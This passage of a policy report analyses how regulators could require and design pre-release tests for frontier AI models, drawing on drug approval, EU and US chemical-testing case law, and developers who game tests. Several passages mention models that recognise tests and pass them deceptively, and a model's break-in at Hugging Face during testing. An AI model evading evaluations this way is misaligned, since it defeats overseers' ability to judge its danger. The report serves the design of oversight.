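Salvador bases most of his scheme on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, although it also has stages. It would cover any model whose planned training exceeded a large computing threshold:

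- Before training, the developer would describe the model, estimate how its abilities would progress and agree on safety and security measures. The regulator would then decide whether to authorise the training.
- During training, the regulator would list the conditions for legal release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one.
- After training, the developer would carry out the experiments and the regulator would check the results. An approved model would receive a document stating how the developer could release it and what safety measures had to continue.

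Linking each experiment to a condition for release before anyone has seen the results would avoid many of the arguments that followed the release of Claude Fable 5. But Salvador acknowledges that regulators don't yet have a complete list of conditions or reliable experiments to test them. He therefore puts better evaluation methods among his most urgent recommendations. Until those methods exist, a regulator with a duty to approve models might have to choose between blocking nearly everything and approving models on weak evidence.

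He also points to aviation's safety record, with two deaths on American commercial flights between 2010 and his report. This record is encouraging, but approval is only one of the reasons flying is safe, and engineers know far more about why aircraft fail than anyone knows about why AI models do.

The two Senate bills under discussion in September 2026 were less ambitious. One included the power to block unsafe models, though even that is closer to the 1938 drug law than to full approval. Such a power means developers don't have to wait indefinitely if the regulator is slow, but a regulator with too few staff may miss a dangerous model.

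### Where AI models differ from drugs

An approved drug keeps the same chemical composition, but developers update their AI models and connect them to new tools. A regulator can't repeat a $13m test after every update, but it could afford to run a $0.2m screening test each time and the full test only when the screening finds a possible problem. EU officials have proposed their own tiered method for AI evaluations.

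The FDA also approves a drug for particular uses, so Isakov and colleagues can match the standard of proof to the disease. A general-purpose model has many uses, from writing software to answering medical questions, and approving each one separately would be impractical. A regulator could instead approve each form of access. It might require little evidence for release to vetted security firms, more for public release with filters, and much more for publication of the model's weights. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5.

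Gradual release starts with vetted partners, who are poor stand-ins for attackers. Months of trouble-free use by security firms could show that a model is reliable, but would reveal little about what a criminal could do with it. Red-teaming and uplift trials have to test that. Drug trials largely avoid this problem because the people in a phase 3 trial have the disease the drug is meant to treat, so their experience is a fair guide to what will happen to later patients.

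Unlike a drug in a trial, a model may recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises the screening test will probably recognise the full test too, so the second stage may miss the same dangerous models as the first. In the running example, if one in ten dangerous models passed both tests by recognising them, the expected cost of the two-stage policy would rise from $24.8m to $33.3m. The regulator could reduce this risk by choosing a second stage that doesn't depend only on the model's behaviour, such as an examination of its internal states.

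Unlike a drug in storage, a model can do damage before release, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Developers also use new models internally. Salvador lists unapproved internal use among the main enforcement problems and wants regulation to begin before training. The drug equivalent is the FDA's review before phase 1, which protects trial participants. An early review for AI should also protect outsiders, for instance by checking that the developer can contain the model and stop a test quickly.

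The stages of AI testing have to fit into weeks, with restricted release while the longer tests continue. In Sertkaya and colleagues' data, a drug takes about seven years from the start of phase 1 to approval, by which time most AI models would be long out of date.

That arrangement works only if the developer can withdraw the model. In 1937 FDA inspectors could still collect the remaining bottles of poisonous medicine, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off. Neither remedy works for a model whose weights are public. A regulator can still test an open-weight model in stages, but it must finish every stage, including any confirming test, before the developer publishes the weights.

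## Checking that a testing requirement is legally proportionate

Whether a test is worth its cost and whether a regulator can lawfully require it are separate questions. In the EU, public bodies' measures must satisfy the principle of proportionality, including when the AI Office asks a developer for a particular evaluation. American law has no single equivalent, but it requires agencies to justify their demands in other ways.

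### The three questions in EU law

A measure is proportionate if it helps to achieve a legitimate aim (suitable), no less burdensome measure would achieve that aim equally well (necessary), and its burden is not excessive for its benefit (balanced). Suppose the AI Office ordered a three-month laboratory trial to find out whether a model could help novices make a biological weapon. The trial would be unsuitable if the model's filters blocked every relevant question, so that nobody learned what the model could do without them. It would be unnecessary if a two-day planning exercise gave equally good evidence. It would be unbalanced if it delayed a useful model for months to check for a danger that hardly any experts thought likely.

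A leading case on uncertain risks concerned antibiotics in animal feed. In 1998 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, banned several of them because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. *Precautionary principle*, an article on the case, notes that Pfizer was the world's only producer of one of them, virginiamycin. Pfizer argued that the Council had misjudged the risk, but the court rejected all its claims, according to a summary by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP, 2002). The judgment allows a regulator to act before the evidence is conclusive, provided that the risk appears "adequately backed up by the scientific data available at the time".

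EU courts leave regulators wide discretion on technical matters. In *Nouryon Functional Chemicals BV and Others v European Chemicals Agency* (2025), the EU General Court said it checks whether an agency followed the procedure, stated the facts accurately, misused its powers or made a manifest error. A company that disputes a technical judgment has to produce enough evidence to make that judgment implausible, not just show that another expert would have disagreed.

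The case also shows that the agency's duty to assess whether a test was necessary depended on who had chosen the test. The European Chemicals Agency had ordered four companies to study a chemical's effects on reproduction in rats, and the companies argued that a smaller screening study should come first. The court rejected this argument because EU legislation itself required the larger study once earlier results had raised a concern. The agency had no choice about which study to order, so it did not have to consider whether the larger one was necessary.

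Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models but does not name the tests, so the AI Office should expect to justify its choice of test. If lawmakers wrote a particular test into the Act, a developer would probably have to challenge the legislation rather than the Office's choice.

### Two demands for chemical tests that failed

The European Chemicals Agency can also demand tests that the legislation does not list, but it has to show more to justify them. *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2024) gives three conditions. The substance must pose a potential risk, the existing information must leave that risk unclear, and the new information must have a realistic possibility of leading to better risk management.

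The condition about risk management is close to value-of-information reasoning. The board relied on it in 2015 to annul a demand for a study of carbon tetrachloride, a toxic industrial chemical. Companies already had to control the chemical tightly, and the agency could not show that the controls were inadequate, as the law firm Fieldfisher explains in *The BoA rejects ECHA's requirement for a particular study*.

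The 2024 decision concerned DPHP, a chemical that makes plastics flexible. Studies in rats suggested that it might disrupt thyroid hormones, so the agency ordered its manufacturer, BASF, to test it on tadpoles. Because DPHP hardly dissolves in water, the agency told BASF to dissolve it in acetone, coat the tadpoles' food with the solution and let the acetone evaporate.

The board agreed that the risk needed clarifying and that the answer could lead to better controls. It also held that a test need not give a definitive answer, as long as it can contribute to one. But BASF had tried the feeding method with sunflower oil in place of DPHP. Thirty percent of the tadpoles on acetone-treated food died, three times the acceptable rate, with no such deaths among those on untreated food. The agency could not explain the difference, so the board annulled the demand.

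The agency first had to explain why the test would work. Once BASF produced convincing evidence that it would not, the agency had to rebut that evidence. An AI developer could similarly challenge a test that had broken software, or one that its model reliably recognised as a test. The AI Office would be safer if it tried out an unusual test before requiring it.

### Applying the three questions to AI evaluations

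The fullest attempt to apply proportionality to AI tests is *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, which Carlos Mougan, Lauritz Morlock and 20 others published in *Science* in February 2026. It grew out of workshops that the AI Office held for evaluators. According to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026), nine of the authors are from the AI Office and two from the Commission's research centre. They wrote in a personal capacity, so their proposals do not bind the AI Office.

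Mougan and colleagues treat suitability as a question of how much a test reveals about a risk. They suggest four criteria:

- **Realistic:** the test reflects real conditions, including incomplete information and human behaviour.
- **Sensitive:** it can detect meaningful changes in performance, so it is neither so easy that models get full marks nor so hard that they all score near zero.
- **Specific:** it measures something that matters to the risk in question, such as an ability an attacker would need.
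- **Rigorous:** it measures what it is supposed to measure, and does so reliably.

("Sensitive" and "specific" have broader meanings here than the statistical terms in the running example.)

A test can meet each criterion to varying degrees, and Mougan and colleagues would decide case by case how much is enough. They also want evaluators to consider the whole path from a model's output to actual harm, including who has access to the model and which other systems it works with.

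To judge necessity, the regulator also has to measure the burden a test imposes. A test can be intrusive, for example by requiring access to sensitive components of the model or disrupting its users. It also takes resources to develop and run, including computing, time and staff.

Mougan and colleagues then imagine plotting every available test on a graph of burden against effectiveness. Each method forms a curve, because evaluators can run it with more or fewer tasks, or give the model better tools. A test counts as necessary only if it is on the frontier, meaning that no other test is at least as effective and less burdensome.

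This rules out wasteful tests but may leave many others. The broad and strict tests in the running example would both remain if they cost the same, since each is better at something. Measurements of effectiveness are also uncertain. If the remaining differences between two tests are negligible for the risk concerned, Mougan and colleagues would treat the tests as equally effective and allow only the less burdensome one. They leave the regulator to judge when a difference is negligible.

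In the balancing step, the regulator chooses a point on the frontier. The choice should reflect the latest estimate of the model's risk and the regulator's confidence in it. If no estimate exists yet, the regulator can start from early signs such as the training data, the likely number of users or a plan to publish the weights. The developer's size and capacity also matter, as does how far it caused its own difficulties. Difficulties that arose because the developer announced a launch date before leaving time for tests would presumably carry little weight.

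The regulator should also discount the benefit of a test whose accuracy nobody knows. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) argues similarly that when AI systems assess people, for example in hiring, a benefit that rests on an inference should count only as far as evidence supports the inference.

To avoid misjudging the balance, Mougan and colleagues recommend testing in tiers. Evaluators start with a cheap test, such as multiple-choice questions, which can clear a weak model. They move on to longer, more realistic tests if the result is inconclusive, if the model gets nearly full marks, or if other evidence suggests a higher risk. They stop when they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

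### A case study of three hacking tests

Mougan and colleagues illustrate the method with one scenario, in which an attacker uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing sets of tests:

| Method | What it involves | Main advantage | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | The model gets the relevant pieces of code, into which the testers have put flaws | A failure is informative | Low |
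| BountyBench | The model attempts tasks from several parts of an attack, in conditions like those of a security expert | Shows where a model gets stuck | Higher, because evaluators must set up and connect several systems |
| CyberGym | The model has to find and exploit a larger and more varied set of flaws | Realistic, with statistically stronger results | Apparently the highest |

All three methods are arguably suitable for this scenario, although none covers every kind of cyber-attack. HonestCyberEval is less realistic because real attackers don't know where to look, so a success is only a weak sign of danger. The necessity question eliminates none of the three, because each has some versions on the frontier, whose effectiveness neither of the other methods can match at a lower burden.

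The choice among the three methods depends on balancing. A regulator might require HonestCyberEval by default and replace it with BountyBench or CyberGym if there were signs of higher risk. Mougan and colleagues do not say how strong those signs should be, and they give no figures for the methods' cost or accuracy. Their case study shows how to organise the comparison, but a regulator would need this missing information to complete it.

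Progress in AI has also changed the answer for the strongest models. Two months after the paper appeared, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at hacking that requiring HonestCyberEval would have been pointless. For such a model, a regulator should go straight to a harder test or to testing the safeguards. The tiered method allows this because regulators using it consider earlier evidence of risk.

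The paper's account of burden covers intrusiveness and resources, which capture what a test does to the developer and its users. It leaves out harm to outsiders, which can be serious when a test encourages a model to hack, as the break-in at Hugging Face in July showed. It also leaves out what the public loses when testing delays a useful model. A regulator should include both in the burden before weighing it against the benefit.

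### Why a proportionate test may change no decision

Mougan and colleagues consider a test effective if it provides information about a risk, whether or not it improves a decision. Such a test can have no value in a value-of-information analysis. This happens in the running example if the prior probability of danger is 25 percent and the other figures, which are all assumptions, stay the same.

The broad test can seem proportionate even though its result would not change the regulator's decision. The regulator should restrict any model whose probability of danger is above 3 percent. A flag from the test would raise this model's probability to 60 percent, and a clean result would lower it to 4 percent, so the regulator would restrict the model either way and gain nothing from the test. Yet the test is suitable because it reveals a lot about the risk, and it is necessary if no cheaper test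 is as informative. It also seems balanced, because its $13m cost, including delay, does not look excessive beside a possible loss of $2,000m.

This test would probably fail the chemicals agency's condition about better risk management, because neither result would change how the regulator handles the model. No EU court appears to have decided whether the condition applies to AI tests. The AI Office could adopt the condition voluntarily by stating in every demand what it would do after each possible result.

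Even that condition requires only a realistic possibility of improvement, without weighing the size of the improvement against the cost. At a prior of 1 percent, the broad test would meet the condition, because a flag would lead the regulator to restrict a model that it would otherwise release. But the test is worth only $5.6m, less than half its cost, so a court would probably uphold a requirement that fails a value-of-information analysis.

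Courts have good reason to be lenient here. If the prior were 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the same test would be worth $23.2m, well above its cost. A judge can't tell which prior is right any better than the regulator can, especially in hindsight. If the law required the best possible balance, a developer could overturn almost any requirement by finding an expert with slightly different estimates. How much risk society should accept is also a political choice, which judges generally leave to governments and legislatures. Under EU law, courts therefore check only whether the burden clearly outweighs the benefit, a standard that many different tests can meet.

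The law can also be stricter than a value-of-information analysis. The analysis adds up gains and losses regardless of who they fall on, so it could justify a test that ruined one small developer for a slightly larger gain to the public. Proportionality requires the regulator to consider the burden on that developer and whether a less damaging measure would be enough.

The two approaches also differ on when to stop testing. Under the tiered method, evaluators continue until they are confident enough in their risk estimate. But a regulator can be very unsure how risky a model is and still know what to do about it, as in the earlier example of the cheap filter. A regulator using tiers should therefore ask, before each new tier, whether any result could change its decision.

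### How precaution affects the weighing

The precautionary principle allows public authorities to act against a possible danger before scientists have established how serious it is. *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains how the European Commission intends to apply it. Authorities must first identify a possible harm and evaluate the available science as fully as they can. Their response must be proportionate, consistent with how they treat similar risks, and open to revision as evidence improves. It should not aim at zero risk, and a total ban will sometimes be disproportionate.

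Under the communication, authorities should also compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. The comparison should include an economic analysis where possible, but public health should carry more weight than economic considerations. Mougan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI tests, giving considerable weight to continuing them until evaluators have adequate confidence.

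Giving more weight to harm can make a test more or less valuable, depending on the prior. Suppose the regulator in the running example counts the harm from a dangerous release double, at $4,000m. At a prior of 1 percent, the value of the broad test rises from $5.6m to $23.6m, because the regulator would otherwise release the model and a flag could now prevent a greater loss. At a prior of 5 percent, the value falls from $35.9m to $25.9m, because the regulator would otherwise restrict the model and a mistaken clean result could now lead to a greater loss. At that prior, if the regulator counted the harm more than about 4.6 times, it would restrict the model even after a clean result, and the test would be worth nothing.

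A restriction can also harm health, for instance by keeping a useful model from doctors. A regulator that gives extra weight to health should apply that weight both to the health harms a restriction prevents and to those it causes.

A regulator acting on precaution still needs evidence of risk. The ECHA Board of Appeal holds that neither a purely hypothetical risk nor a failure to prove a substance harmless can justify a demand for tests. By that standard, a regulator could not require an AI test merely because nobody can rule out danger, even though Anthropic and OpenAI have added safeguards for that reason. It could cite results close to a danger threshold, such as those of Claude Opus 4 in biology.

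Under the 2000 communication, authorities may also make companies produce the missing evidence. Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives already have to do so before selling their products. *The precautionary principle*, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, explains that for other products authorities must decide case by case whether the producer should have to prove the absence of danger. A testing requirement is milder than requiring such proof, because it makes the developer pay for evidence without presuming that its model is dangerous.

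The communication was mainly about health and the environment. It is a better fit for a model that might help someone spread a disease than for one that might manipulate voters, so a regulator relying on precaution for risks like voter manipulation should expect more argument.

### What American agencies have to show

In the United States, Executive Order 12866, from 1993, tells federal agencies to choose the approach with the greatest net benefit unless a statute requires something else. This is more demanding than avoiding a clear imbalance between costs and benefits. A White House office reviews the agencies' analysis of major rules before they take effect. White House guidance from 2003 mentions formal methods for valuing additional information when an agency is considering whether to wait for more data. But companies cannot sue to enforce the order, and it does not apply to state laws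 such as California's.

Section 4 of the Toxic Substances Control Act is the closest American model for a power to demand AI tests. It lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) order a company to test a chemical if existing information is insufficient and testing is necessary to fill the gap. According to the EPA, the agency must also find that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or that companies make it in large quantities and exposure may be substantial. In 2016 Congress added a power to order tests that the agency needs for a formal risk evaluation.

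Before using the newer power, the agency must publish a statement of need in which it identifies the missing information, explains how it used the information it already had, and justifies any test on vertebrate animals. It must use screening tests or existing evidence before ordering advanced tests, unless it already knows enough to justify skipping that step. It must also consider what different test methods would cost and whether laboratories have the capacity to run them.

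A federal appeals court in Washington enforced these duties strictly when it annulled an order the agency had issued in March 2022. The order required seven companies to find out whether long-term exposure to 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a liquid used in making other chemicals, harmed reproduction in quail. Henderson (2024) gives the court's reasons in *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*.

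The agency had considered alternatives to animal testing and estimated the cost of the quail test at $288,283, but it kept this material in spreadsheets that the companies saw only after they sued. The court refused to count unpublished reasons. It also found that the agency had not considered, even in private, whether laboratories were available. The agency's published order mentioned studies of other animals without explaining why the results could not be applied to birds.

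The court did accept that the agency needed data on birds, and that it did not have to show that they encountered the chemical at harmful levels. It also accepted speed as a reason for using an order instead of a rule. (One of the three judges did not join the parts of the opinion on exposure and speed.)

The American court thus demanded a more detailed public justification than the EU General Court usually does. But section 4, as Henderson describes it, does not require that the result might lead to better risk management. The agency must need the information for its evaluation, but the evaluation could reach the same conclusion whatever the bird test showed. For AI, a good legal standard would combine the American duty to publish reasons with the European condition about risk management.

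Under the American orders, a company can also submit existing studies in place of a new test, and the agency has cancelled several demands after receiving good enough evidence. An AI regulator could offer the same option, allowing developers to submit results from a model's predecessor.

Legal challenges take much longer than AI tests. The quail case ended 27 months after the order, and the tadpole case took 20 months. In *BASF Grenzach GmbH v European Chemicals Agency* (2019), a case about the antibacterial triclosan, the company's appeal to the agency's own board automatically suspended the demand. The board upheld most of it but moved the deadline from September 2016 to December 2018. The company then went to the EU courts, where it had to request a suspension separately. The court refused because the company had not shown urgency.

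A two-year delay would outlast most AI models. If a model is on wide release while its developer challenges a test, the developer can gain from the challenge even if it expects to lose. Keeping the model on restricted release during the case would remove much of that gain, but the regulator would need separate grounds for the restriction.

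## Allowing for developers who adapt to the rule

The calculation so far treats a test's sensitivity and specificity as fixed. But a developer that runs the test itself and benefits from a clean result can change them by repeating the test, choosing what to report or training the model to pass. The developer may also respond to the requirement by building a safer model, which would make the requirement more valuable than the information the test provides.

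### Repeating the test and reporting the best result

In the running example, whose figures are all assumptions, a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of passing the broad test. Suppose the developer runs the test five times and reports only the best result. If the runs are independent, a dangerous model will fail all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so it has a 41 percent chance of passing at least once, while a safe model is almost certain to do so.

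The table compares this with a developer who reports every run. Values are in millions of dollars, before costs, and assume the regulator knows how many runs there were.

| Runs | Chance that a dangerous model gets at least one clean result | Value if the developer reports only the best run | Value if it reports every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 35.9 | 35.9 |
| 2 | 19% | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 5 | 41% | 17.3 | 52.9 |
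| 9 | 61% | 0 | 56.0 |

A second try does no harm here, because it mostly rescues safe models from false alarms. By the fifth, the test has lost half its value. With nine runs, a regulator who thought there had been only one would lose $2.4m more per model than if it had restricted every model without a test. The same nine runs, fully reported, would be worth nearly as much as perfect information. (Real runs of one test share its blind spots, so they would add less than the last column suggests.)

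A developer can do this in good faith. About four in five flags are false alarms, so an engineer who sees one has good reason to suspect a mistake and rerun the test. Suppose, as before, that the developer bears the full $60m cost of a restriction but only $200m of the harm from a dangerous release. After one flag, rerunning the test would be worth about $36m to the developer on average, and might cost $2m.

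To prevent selective reporting, the regulator should require developers to register each test before running it and to report every run they start, including those they abandon. The registration should state the model version, the number of runs, the scoring rule and what counts as a technical failure. Since 2005, medical journals have similarly refused to publish clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance. The regulator also needs a way to find unreported runs, such as access to the developer's computing logs, and should treat a missing result as a warning sign.

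### When a firm with a bad product still applies

Economists and statisticians have studied what happens when applicants know more about their products than the regulator does. In the model of Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, the regulator first announces how it will judge the evidence. A company that knows whether its drug works then decides whether to pay for a trial. If the drug is useless, the company still applies when

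a × G > C

where a is the chance that a useless drug passes, G is the profit from approval and C is the cost of the trial.

Suppose a trial costs $10m and a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of passing. If approval is worth $100m, a company with a useless drug would lose $5m on average by applying, so it stays out. If approval is worth $1bn, the company would gain $40m on average, so it applies. If companies submit 20 useless drugs for every useful one, and a useful drug has an 80 percent chance of passing, 56 percent of the approved drugs would be useless. A test that is adequate for a modest product can therefore be far too lenient for a lucrative one.

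Bates and colleagues apply this to the US Food and Drug Administration, assuming that the trials cost $50m in total. By their figures, requiring two successful trials deters companies with useless drugs unless approval is worth more than $80bn. That threshold falls to $10bn for one trial at a stricter level than usual, and to $2bn for one trial at the ordinary 2.5 percent level, if it also cost $50m. The $2bn threshold is a reason for caution about the agency's new default of one trial plus supporting evidence. Bates and colleagues make a related criticism of Isakov and colleagues, whose much looser standards for some deadly diseases don't account for the useless drugs those standards would attract.

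Their solution is to allow more profit when the evidence is stronger, so that a company with a bad product can't expect to make money from its trial. In the running example, a safe model is eight times as likely as a dangerous one to produce a clean result. The regulator could cap the developer's profit, before subtracting the $5m price of the test, at $40m after a clean result and about $1.1m after a flag. A developer with a dangerous model could then expect an average allowed profit of exactly $5m, so it would gain nothing by taking the test. A developer with a safe model could expect about $32m. A regulator would probably find it easier to cap the number of users than the profit.

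The model leaves out lawsuits and damage to reputation, which also deter companies with bad products from applying. It also assumes that the company knows for certain whether its product is bad. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) relaxes that assumption and allows for companies that dislike risk. It shows that a decision to apply reveals something about the company's beliefs. For example, if wide release were worth $60m to a developer that bore none of the harm, and the broad test cost $30m, the developer would take the test only if it thought the chance of danger was below 43 percent. At the actual price of $5m, it would take the test whatever it believed, so its decision would reveal nothing about its beliefs.

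Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, let companies choose the size of the trial as well. A company with a product worse than those already on the market picks the smallest trial the rules allow, because a small sample leaves more to luck. An AI regulator should therefore set a minimum number of prompts or runs. Hossain and colleagues also find a critical pass mark at which companies with bad products stop applying. Making the standard any stricter than that only keeps out good products. In their model, the critical chance of a false approval is roughly

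(fixed cost + cost of the smallest allowed trial)/revenue from approval

For a cancer drug with $5bn in revenue, Hossain and colleagues put the critical chance at between 10 and 20 percent, which would allow a much looser standard than the usual one. But the regulator has to know each company's costs and revenue. The median fixed cost they use, $648m, also includes research and development. A company has already spent much of that money by the time it decides whether to run a final trial, so that spending no longer deters it. If the company had only the $50m trial left to pay for, the critical chance would be 1 percent.

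AI developers are in a similar position. Once a developer has spent $100m on training, only the cost of the test can deter it from applying. If the law makes every developer take the test, however it plans to release its model, that cost no longer deters anyone from applying. The regulator could preserve the deterrent by requiring the test only from developers that want wide release and letting the others accept restrictions instead.

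### Requirements that developers can pass by mixing models

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* extends these models to AI services that a regulator can judge only by their outputs. A provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence, which sets how much it may earn given the evidence. A provider that breaks the requirements will still enter if it expects to earn more than the fee under at least one of the licences on offer. The ideal rule keeps out every non-compliant provider while letting every compliant one make a profit.

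The paper proves that such a rule exists only if any random mixture of failing systems also fails and a technical condition about borderline cases holds. Checklists usually violate the first condition. Suppose a law allows harmful answers to at most 10 percent of test requests about biology and 10 percent of those about hacking. One model gives harmful answers to 2 percent of the biology requests and 15 percent of the hacking requests, and another does the reverse. Each fails, but a service that sends every request to one of the two at random scores 8.5 percent on both topics and passes. An attacker could still repeat a request until the model that does worse on that topic answered.

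The regulator could close the gap by failing every system that looks like such a mixture, but it would also fail an honest developer whose single model scored 8.5 percent on both. Setting one limit on a weighted average of the scores avoids the problem, though it lets a good score in biology make up for a bad one in hacking. If the regulator can inspect the service, testing every model in it separately is simpler.

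In an experiment with bird photographs, the entry fee was 15. The licence of a compliant image classifier grew to the maximum of 250, while a classifier that relied on the background of the pictures never recovered the fee. The theory assumes that providers act rationally and that test evidence reflects real use, so it does not protect against a model that recognises tests.

### Training to the test

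A developer can also train a model on the test questions or close imitations of them. The developer wants a high score on an ordinary benchmark but a low one on a test for dangerous abilities, which it might get by training the model to refuse or fail the kinds of question the test contains. The model could still have the knowledge and reveal it when asked differently.

Keeping test questions secret helps, but may not be enough. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated six developers competing for 51 groups of customers while an evaluator published their scores. Secret questions narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which skills the secret versions rewarded. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, since they chose many of its features. A regulator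 can still take the precaution of checking that the secret version of a test measures the same abilities as the public one.

In late 2026, two leading AI companies disagreed about how easily developers could game perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A lower score is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity as a shared basis for limits on AI development, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

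On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

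Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called the measure an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes:

- It misses what models learn later, in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3 model but scores lower on Anthropic's overall measure of ability, 137 against 149, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
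- A developer could change its training so that the score got worse while the model stayed just as capable, at almost no cost.
- Companies might shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agree that developers could game perplexity. They suggest that a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet would presumably predict ordinary text badly. They still think perplexity is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and would accept it as one of a wider set of limits.

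*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured its models on a private sample of its own code, so outsiders can't compare the scores with other companies'. A regulator could easily fix this by measuring every model on a secret collection of text. But that wouldn't stop a developer from deliberately worsening its score, because customers don't care how well a model predicts text before the rest of its training.

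Developers care how well the finished model works. A developer that stayed under a limit by lowering its model's general ability would lose sales, so that measure is harder to game. Kaplan wants companies to track general ability, perplexity, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much models speed up AI research.

### Developers who build safer models because of the test

The basic calculation also leaves out the incentive a test gives developers to make a dangerous model safe beforehand, if they know it will probably fail otherwise. Suppose wide release is worth $60m more to a developer than restricted release. Making a dangerous model safe raises its chance of passing the broad test from 10 to 80 percent, which is worth $42m to the developer. If the developer can take the test ten times and report the best result, the same improvement is worth only $21m. Selective reporting therefore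 weakens the incentive to make the model safe, as well as making the test less informative.

Suppose the requirement leads developers to fix most of their dangerous models, reducing the prior probability that a model is dangerous from 5 to 0.5 percent. If the regulator keeps restricting flagged models and releasing cleared ones, its expected loss falls from $24.1m to $13.2m per model. The $10.9m difference, minus whatever developers spend on the improvements, is a benefit of the requirement.

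A regulator who then repeated the basic calculation with the new prior would conclude that the test was worthless, because a flagged model would have only a 2.2 percent chance of being dangerous, too low to justify a restriction. But if the regulator dropped the test or stopped acting on flags, developers would lose their reason to build safer models, and the danger could return. Continuing to restrict flagged models keeps the threat credible, but costs about $3.2m more per model than releasing all of them. The regulator may be able to save some of the $13m testing cost by testing a random share of models.

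The incentive can also discourage a developer from looking for dangers voluntarily, because it may fear a bad result. Penalties should therefore be heavier for hiding a result than for reporting a bad one. The incentive also does little if nobody knows how to remove the danger, which may be true of some dangers found by testing how a model tends to behave.

Some of the best evidence that honest testing changes firms' behaviour comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. Esther Duflo and colleagues described an experiment there in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013). For randomly chosen factories, the regulator assigned the auditor, a central fund paid a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors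 reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

### Who should run the test

An AI regulator has four main choices:

| Who runs the test | Main advantage | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows the model best and can start at once | Gains from a clean result and controls what others see |
| An auditor it hires | Brings outside skills and a reputation to protect | Wants the developer to hire it again |
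| An evaluator embedded in the company | Can see internal records and unreleased models | Depends on the developer for continued access |
| A government body | Can have legal powers and needs no fee from the developer | May lack staff, or favour its own country's companies |

If a biased auditor in the running example overlooked a third of all flags, the broad test's value would fall from $35.9m to $10.6m, less than its $13m cost. The regulator could therefore justify paying up to about $25m more for an auditor who reported every flag.

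The White House accord relies on auditors or evaluators that the companies bring in. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified or what counts as independence, or set out how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might have helped design the controls it is checking, or might agree to leave the main risks out of its review. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these matters open.

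Two companies have recently let evaluators work inside them. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

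In November OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These evaluators are well placed to notice that a developer ran a test five times and reported only one run, if their scope includes the records of test runs. Unlike bank examiners, they work at the company's invitation, and the company could presumably end the arrangement.

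The limits on publication matter most if the public report is the regulator's only source. A redaction could hide the result that would have changed the regulator's decision, and a report that arrives after release comes too late to affect that decision. A testing rule should therefore give the evaluator the right to send the full report to the regulator and the developer at the same time, and let the developer redact only the public version.

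The regulator can also copy the Gujarat reforms by assigning evaluators itself, paying them from a common fund and having a second team repeat some of the tests. Rechecking is harder for AI than for factory smoke because two competent teams may disagree about what a model can do. Rechecking would work best for tests with a fixed procedure, where a large difference between the teams' results would need an explanation.

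## Choosing when probabilities and harms are disputed

Even if no developer could game a test, its estimated value would depend on numbers that experts dispute. The running example assumes a 5 percent chance that the model is dangerous, and a loss of $2,000m if the regulator allows a dangerous model to be released. A sceptic can object that nobody knows either figure for the worst AI harms, so the result only reflects the assumptions of whoever did the calculation.

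### The case against numbers for catastrophes

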